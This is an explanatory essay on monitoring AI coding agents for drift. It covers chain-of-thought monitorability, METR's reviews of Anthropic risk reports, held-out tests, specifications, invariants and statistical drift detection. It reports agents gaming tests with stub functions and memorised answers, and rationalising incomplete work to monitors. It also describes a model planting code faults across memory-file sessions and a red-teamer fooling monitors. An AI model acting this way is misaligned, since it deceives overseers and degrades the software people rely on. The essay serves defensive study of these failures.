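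Agents also rationalise poor work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 often justified incomplete solutions by calling a problem "expected" or "unlikely to affect core functionality". METR sees this as a possible sign that the model tends to obscure what is happening from a monitor. The model may instead have learned to finish tasks and written whatever let it move on. In either case, a monitor that accepts the justification will miss that the agent has lowered its standard.

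### Reasoning that training has shaped

A model's chain of thought is most informative when the model has had no incentive to make it look good. If a company rewards reasoning that doesn't mention cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from whatever scores the model during training.

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that this separation had failed. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes covered operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and maths problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that their ability to reason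 opaquely or keep secrets was affected.

The share of reasoning that is unreliable could be lower or higher than 8%. The reward code may have ignored most of what it saw, in which case little changed, but a habit learned in office tasks could also carry over to coding. Nobody can measure the effect directly without a version of the same model trained without the error. The August report returned to the subject, and Zvi summarised that part under a heading about exposing the reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

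Models can also inherit habits from older models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from the transcripts of older models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the earliest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. So a company could stop grading reasoning and still have a model with some of the habits that grading taught its predecessors.

### How long this evidence will last

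OpenAI's researchers were fairly optimistic about the near term in December 2025. They tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first and then stayed roughly level. Two runs are a small sample, though, and the researchers warned that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

The researchers were more worried about model size. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. To test this, they trained models of different sizes. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computing power, and they call this extra computation the monitorability tax. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

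In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, so the December results may not be permanent. A drop in monitorability doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hiding its intentions, because shorter reasoning or a larger model could also leave a monitor with less to read. Drift is harder to detect in either case.

People disagree about what will happen to models' reasoning and how much monitoring should rely on it. OpenAI hopes that reading chains of thought can become a main layer of control, and has called on researchers to preserve the ability to do so for as long as possible. Those who favour relying on it argue that models still seem bad at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When models reasoned at length, their success rate rose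 from about 0% to 3.8% with Mythos Preview. Both sides can cite this result, because the rate is still low but has risen.

Zvi objects that Anthropic's safety case assumes people will detect misbehaviour mainly by reading the model's reasoning. This assumption fails wherever nobody reads the reasoning, and it is weaker if models can guess when that is. Access to the reasoning still helps monitors a lot in most tests, so the objection doesn't show that they should ignore it. But a company should also know how well its monitors perform on actions alone. If they perform poorly, a new model with less informative reasoning could suddenly weaken the whole system, even if the company recalibrates its thresholds.

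### What METR could check

Almost everything public about these systems comes from the companies that run them. METR has had the closest look of any outside group. For its review of the February report on Opus 4.6, METR received the full text, including five passages removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the redactions were reasonable overall, but that some information from one of them could be public.

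METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It found most of the evidence clearly presented but faulted the reasoning in several places. The model may have behaved better in some behavioural tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model's abilities were limited, and METR did not trust the survey to catch a new and worrying ability.

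METR was uncertain about one claim that matters directly for monitoring: that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment. The experiments behind this claim had not used strong methods, such as extra training, to test how well the model could conceal things. Anthropic also told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems. These probably made the model look better at concealment than it was, which was mildly reassuring, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in the other experiments.

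In these reviews, METR was checking an argument and depended on Anthropic for much of the evidence. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

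METR has also tested the monitors themselves by having one of its researchers spend three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR infers that current models would find disabling or fooling the monitors very hard, because they have to do such planning in writing. The inference depends on monitors continuing to see informative reasoning. The exercise also tested deliberate evasion, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitors detect an agent that drifts by accident.

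This kind of access is not yet routine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Zvi points out that the trust with the power to request an outside review had not requested one for Anthropic's August report.

### Drift across many sessions

A monitor that reviews sessions one at a time can catch an agent that keeps making the same recognisable mistake. Suppose a mistake occurs in 20 sessions and the monitor catches it 30% of the time. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. Anthropic makes a similar argument about models with dangerous goals, because it expects such models would usually act on those goals more than once. The argument fails if the monitor misses the mistake for the same reason every time.

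Monitoring also fails when no single session contains a mistake. In the guest-account example, three changes together let guests export files, but each change matched its own request. Even a monitor that caught every session that departed from its instructions would flag none of the three. Running the monitor twenty times or using a better model would not help, because the problem does not appear in any of the logs it reads.

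A problem can also spread over several sessions through memory files. Anthropic trained an experimental model to put faults into code only after it had worked through several contexts with the same memory file. The company's audit did not detect this, but its separate monitoring caught the harmful behaviour because the model eventually wrote the faulty code in a session the monitors could read. With gradual drift, there may be no single session that shows the harm.

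One remedy is to give the monitor more sessions at once, but the benchmark results suggest that it would then miss more, since recall fell from 87% to 32% when harmless work surrounded the suspect part. Summaries shorten the material, but a summary of the guest-account sessions may leave out a detail about inherited settings because that detail only becomes important with the third change.

Long tasks raise the same problem inside a single session. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built for long-running work had acted against its instructions. OpenAI responded by monitoring sequences of actions. A sequence can be wrong even if each step is allowed. An agent might copy customer records to a test server, which its task requires, then give a contractor's account access to that server to fix a bug. Both steps are routine, but the contractor can now read the customer records. To detect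 this at the second step, a monitor needs information about what the first step put on the server.

To follow a sequence across sessions, the monitor also has to group related actions. Grouping them by what they affect would work better than grouping them by agent, which would fail for the guest accounts because three agents may have made the three changes for three different engineers. A monitor that collected every change to the export permission, including changes to the groups that hold it, could show a person all three together, but someone would first have to decide that the export permission was worth following.

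## Comparing behaviour with a reference the agent cannot change

Once somebody decides that the export permission is worth tracking, they can write down what it should be. A company can then check each new version of the service directly against a rule such as "guests cannot export files", however many sessions and agents contributed to the version.

The rule is only useful if agents can't edit it, because the tests and documents inside a codebase tend to change along with the code. Telling agents to leave it alone is weak protection. Storing the rule where agents have no write permission and having a named person approve every change is safer. The program that runs the check needs the same protection, since an agent that can edit it can change the result without changing the rule.

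Companies can use four kinds of reference that the agent cannot change: held-out tests, written specifications, invariants (properties that must hold after every change), and fixed sets of tasks that they rerun on each new model or version of the codebase.

### Held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used held-out tests, which the agent could not see or edit, to measure how much visible tests overstate the quality of the agent's work. It set 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined those features, as real users would. In the database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test might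 need both in one query. The specification said that users would combine features, so the held-out tests added no new requirements.

The score is the difference between two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between Claude Code's scores on visible and held-out tests averaged 43–48 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and larger programs tended to have bigger ones. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

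Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, warns against this, because an agent that makes an honest mistake can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The distinction matters less for detecting drift, since the program departs from the specification in both cases. But a single measurement of the gap shows only that the program falls short of the specification. To detect drift, a company would have to measure the gap on successive versions and see whether it grows.

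Testers, customers, or a model working from the request in a separate session can write the held-out tests, and no one else should be able to edit them. The tests go stale when requirements change or when their contents leak to the agent. If an engineer pastes a failing held-out test into the agent's session, the agent can write code to fit it. Telling the agent only which feature failed reveals less about the test, but the team will still need to write new tests from time to time.

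### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, which sells security software that controls access to computer systems, uses hidden tests instead of code review. Its three-person AI team started in July 2025 with the rule that people would write no code. McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, describes the resulting "software factory" in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. People don't review the code there either.

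The agents soon began taking shortcuts. A function containing only the line "return true" passes any test that expects "true", whatever the function was supposed to check. Adding tests to the codebase was not enough, because an agent could just as easily rewrite a test to match the code.

The team turned to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. In an access-management product, a scenario might follow a new employee who requests access to a shared folder, receives it, and loses it on changing departments. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026), Willison, a programmer who visited StrongDM in October 2025, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers. He calls the company's ban on reviewing code its most interesting rule.

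StrongDM's agents built working copies of services such as Slack, Okta and Google Drive in order to run thousands of scenarios an hour. According to Willison, the agents worked from the services' public documentation, and the team required the copies to work with popular public client libraries, which other programs use to communicate with those services. These libraries are a useful outside reference because the agents cannot change them to suit a faulty copy. A copy can still differ from the real service in behaviour that neither the documentation nor the libraries cover, so software that passes against the copy may fail with the real service.

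StrongDM says that people define the scenarios, along with the product's purpose and constraints, but McCarthy's account shows a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models draft at least some. McCarthy also says only that scenarios are "often" outside the codebase, so agents may be able to read or edit the rest. He gives no defect rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios catch as many defects as reviewers would have.

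### The judge behind the score

Many scenarios have no single correct output, so StrongDM uses a language model to judge them. Its "satisfaction" score is the fraction of runs through the scenarios that probably satisfied the user. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that this is circular, because the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. Hiding the scenarios stops the coding agent from tailoring its work to the test, but the judge may still share the agent's misconceptions.

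How much this matters for drift depends on which failures the judge misses. Suppose 90% of runs satisfy the user, and the judge passes all of those but also wrongly passes 30% of the bad runs. Measured satisfaction is then 93%. If true satisfaction falls to 80%, measured satisfaction falls to 86%, which understates the decline but still shows it. But if the judge misses every new failure because it makes the same assumption as the coding agent, measured satisfaction stays at 93%.

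People can check for this by scoring a random sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge is also part of the reference, so its instructions and model should stay fixed between comparisons. When the company replaces the judge, it should have the new one rescore some old runs to show how much of any change in satisfaction comes from the change of judge.

### Specifications and proofs

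Scenarios and tests cover particular cases. A formal specification states in mathematical terms what must be true of the result for every allowed input, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. For the export button, a specification might require the file to contain every row of the table exactly once. A proof that the code meets this requirement would cover tables of any size.

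However, a proof shows only that a program meets its stated requirements. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On 164 short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the verifier had proved properties such as that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right. Only 1.9% tied the proof to a definition in a separate specification. The remaining 3.4% stated some requirement of their own, which may have been sensible.

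A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification may require too little. In one of the researchers' examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, which a model also writes. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the system's verified programs failed hidden tests.

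Models are especially poor at writing specifications from code that is already wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when models received a requirement and a faulty program, they could write specifications that were too weak or that described the faulty behaviour as correct. More advanced prompts did not fully solve this. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.26 out of 1 for completeness because many of the checks it wrote were too weak to reject faulty programs.

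The person with authority over a feature should write its specification, or at least approve a plain-language version before a model has seen the code. The agent that writes the code should not be able to edit the specification. The specification becomes outdated when that person changes their mind. If the company decides to leave twelve dummy accounts out of exports, correct code will fail a check against a specification that requires every row. The failure is still useful because someone then has to confirm that the requirement has changed.

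### What served as the reference for Bun

Few companies have a complete specification for their software, but an existing program can serve as one when the goal is to reproduce it. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to about 64 Claude agents worked at once, and that the translation added about a million lines in 11 days.

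The main reference was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux it made almost 1.4 million checks. Reviewing agents also used the Zig code as a second reference, looking for places where the translation behaved differently. Sumner checked their work and read much of the code side by side.

Unlike StrongDM's scenarios, these tests were visible to the agents, which worked through lists of failing tests. Earlier in the project, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents took a shortcut and replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped or deleted. This check doesn't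 rule out that an agent weakened a test by editing it, and Sumner mentions no technical barrier to doing so. Comparing the test files from before and after the port would show whether this happened.

The port passed the whole test suite on every platform but still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from about 8.4 million to 270,272. No test stored enough file names to exceed the new limit, but some real projects did.

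In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust this suite to check a million unreviewed lines when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Andrew Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Bun's developers, but his question is a good one. By Sumner's own count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that the suite had missed in the last Zig release.

Sumner wanted the new version of Bun to behave like the old one, so a bug in both is not drift. The suite therefore did not have to show that Bun was correct to detect drift. The 19 regressions are the better measure of what the suite missed, although they include only the differences that somebody has noticed.

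The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks people overstate the importance of Bun's agents having an existing program to compare with. He believes AI can produce equally complex software wherever people can build a way to verify it. That is much harder for a new feature, which has no earlier version. Tests written outside the project can help where they exist. According to the release notes for version 1.4, Bun added 1,517 tests from Node.js, an older tool it aims to be compatible with. Node.js's developers wrote those tests for their own product, so the tests don't depend on the assumptions of Bun's team or its agents. Bun's copies will become outdated as Node.js changes.

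### Properties that must hold after every change

An invariant is narrower than a specification because it covers only what must remain true whatever else changes, such as "guests cannot export files". After every merge, an automatic check could log in as a guest and try to export a file. The check would fail on the third of the three changes that together gave guests this ability. Because it tests the result, nobody has to work out how the changes combine.

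Somebody has to think of the invariant first. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA, the hazard analysis that Carlucci and colleagues applied to AI developers. The analyst lists the people a system affects and what each values, restates each value as a possible loss, and works out what behaviour could cause that loss. In the paper's example, a user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a meeting, and an agent that manages the user's calendar moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the appointment. The user values privacy, so one invariant is that an email must not contain anything that should be kept private from its recipient. The colleagues value timely notice, so another is that the agent must email everyone invited whenever it changes an event.

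Both rules concern where data goes and the order of actions. Separate software can therefore enforce them by intercepting each action, without interpreting the agent's reasoning. It can block some actions, require others, and ask the user about doubtful ones. Doshi and colleagues checked a mathematical model of this design and found no way to break the rules within the limited sequences they searched. They have not yet built the software, and it would depend on accurate labels showing which data is private.

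Software that enforces a rule can be much more effective than an instruction to follow it. Prifti and colleagues gave agents a bug-fixing method in two forms. Written instructions brought no improvement, but when software made the agents go through each step, they fixed 14–22 percentage points more of the bugs. These figures measure success at fixing bugs, not obedience. The enforced version also checked the agents' work and let them correct it, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

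Whoever owns the feature or its security should write the invariant and be the only person who can change it. Invariants tend to weaken as exceptions accumulate. The company might let one customer's guests export files, then another's, until the check passes every day but protects hardly anyone. This control drift is easier to prevent if each exception has an expiry date.

### Frozen sets of tasks

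An invariant either holds or fails, but drift is often a change in how frequently something happens. A company can measure such changes by rerunning a fixed set of tasks. Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, describes a small program that breaks down the commands an AI assistant wants to run, so that other software can decide which ones need a person's approval. The program is therefore part of the assistant's oversight code, yet agents write it and Stannard rarely reads their work.

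Stannard relies instead on thousands of commands with expected results, many taken from the assistant's logs. After each change, the program processes the whole collection in under a minute. Any new command it gets wrong in use is then added to the collection. Stannard says the approach works because the program has one narrow job and its results are easy to check, and that most software is not like this.

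Engineers can use the same method to compare models, keeping the tasks, starting files, tools and grading constant and changing only the model. The set of tasks might include the export request, with the code as it was before the fix, and engineers would record whether each new model raises the time limit for the whole server. They can draw the tasks from past requests and incidents, as the Claude Code team does to test its AI reviewer. A small group should control the set, and coding agents should have no access to it outside the test.

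A fixed set of test tasks becomes less useful when the tasks no longer resemble the company's work, or when they enter a model's training data and it can recall the answers. Adding tasks keeps the set relevant but makes pass rates from different dates incomparable, because December's rate would cover different tasks from June's. The company can avoid this by keeping the original tasks and reporting their results separately.

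### Detecting a slow rise

Suppose agents make unrequested changes in 2% of tasks, and the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. The company has set an alarm to sound if the rate rises by more than 0.5 points from one month to the next. If it measures the rate exactly, the alarm never sounds, because each monthly rise is only 0.2 points. After a year the rate has more than doubled, to 4.4%.

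The cumulative-sum test, a method from industrial quality control, adds up small excesses instead of judging each month alone:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the rate in month t, and μ is the baseline rate. The allowance k is an excess small enough to ignore, often half the rise that the company wants to detect. S starts at 0 and cannot fall below it, so a few good months don't hide later bad ones. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, h.

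With μ = 2, k = 0.5 and h = 2, all in percentage points, the slow rise produces these values:

| Month | Rate, x(t) | x(t) − μ − k | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3.4% | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The alarm sounds in the seventh month. A simpler rule, which sounds when a month's rate is 0.5 points above the original 2%, would have sounded in the third. But real measurements vary by chance. With 1,000 tasks a month and a true rate that stays at 2%, the simpler rule would give a false alarm in about one month in ten, while S would almost never exceed 2. Chance would also move the seventh-month alarm a month or two earlier or later.

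The test works only if μ stays fixed. If the company resets μ every month to the previous month's rate, x(t) − μ is always 0.2, which is less than k, so S stays at 0 however high the rate climbs. Raising k or h to stop false alarms can also hide the increase, so changes to these numbers need an owner and a record too.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Comparing two models at a single point in time also takes a lot of data. The number of tasks needed in each group is roughly:

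n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the rates were equal, the test would report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 2% and 3%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

The company would therefore need about 3,800 tasks for each model. With 500 tasks each, it would expect about 10 unrequested changes from one model and 15 from the other, and would detect the difference only about 17% of the time.

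Running both models on the same frozen tasks can reduce this number, because a task on which both make an unrequested change doesn't help the company determine which is worse. Suppose only the new model makes an unrequested change on 1.5% of tasks, and only the old one does on 0.5%. The overall rates are still 2% for the old model and 3% for the new one, but about 1,600 tasks would be enough. The reduction is smaller if a model's results vary between attempts at the same task, as agents' results often do.

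The unrequested changes also have to be identified. At ten minutes per result, a person would need more than 1,200 hours to review two groups of 3,800. Few companies would pay for that every time they change models, so automatic checks or an AI judge will do most of the reviewing, with the weaknesses already described.

### When a model recognises the test

A frozen set can also mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. METR raised this possibility about Claude Opus 4.6 in its review of Anthropic's risk report. This effect would be a serious problem for measuring drift, because the share of tests that models recognise can change from one model to the next, but its size in ordinary coding is uncertain.

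Suppose two models both make unrequested changes in 4% of ordinary tasks, but in only 1% of tasks they recognise as tests. The older model recognises 20% of the frozen set, so its measured rate is 3.4%. The newer one recognises 70%, so its measured rate is 1.9%. The company would see a large improvement even though the newer model behaves no better in ordinary work.

Artificial details make a test easier for a model to recognise. In a picture of StrongDM's Slack copy that Willison published, simulated employees with numbered usernames all introduce themselves in almost the same words. Some of the software StrongDM tests contains AI agents, and a capable model could probably tell that the employees were not real. Tasks built from real requests and real code are harder to recognise as tests. A company can also have people read a random sample of ordinary sessions and compare the rate of unrequested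 changes with the rate on the frozen set. If the rate is much higher in ordinary sessions, the frozen set's results are a poor guide to everyday work.

Recognising a test matters less when held-out tests are run on finished software. A function that exports rows will normally do the same thing in a test as in production. An agent could write code that detects a test and behaves differently, but a reviewer could find that code in the program.

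### What nobody wrote down

All these references leave out things people took for granted. The engineer who asked for a working export button probably assumed that the rest of the server would stay as it was, but had no reason to say so. Models often notice gaps in a specification if asked, as Sion and April found. If nobody asks, an agent may fill the gap with whatever passes. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found that such hacking was far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only 9 of its 154 problems were ambiguous.

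Some assumptions concern the software as a whole rather than any one request. *Nineteen Features, Zero Architecture* (fffej) describes a developer who let OpenAI's Codex choose, specify, write and test one feature after another for a small library that retries failed operations. After nineteen features, every test passed and the tests ran 80% of the code's lines. But some tests checked nothing, and the agent had attached every feature to a single component that by then took thirteen settings. Each addition was reasonable given the one before. No specification required the design to stay simple, and there was no human reviewer to object. The developer had deliberately removed the checks a real team would have, so this example shows what can happen rather than what usually happens.

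Comparing the software with an earlier version can reveal changes that nobody thought to forbid. Stannard describes another project that prints a list of every function it offers to other programs and compares this with a stored copy. Any difference fails the check. A similar list of the server's settings would have shown the longer time limit. But the check also fails after every change that people wanted, and each time somebody has to approve a new copy. If they approve it without reading the differences, any unrequested changes become part of the reference.
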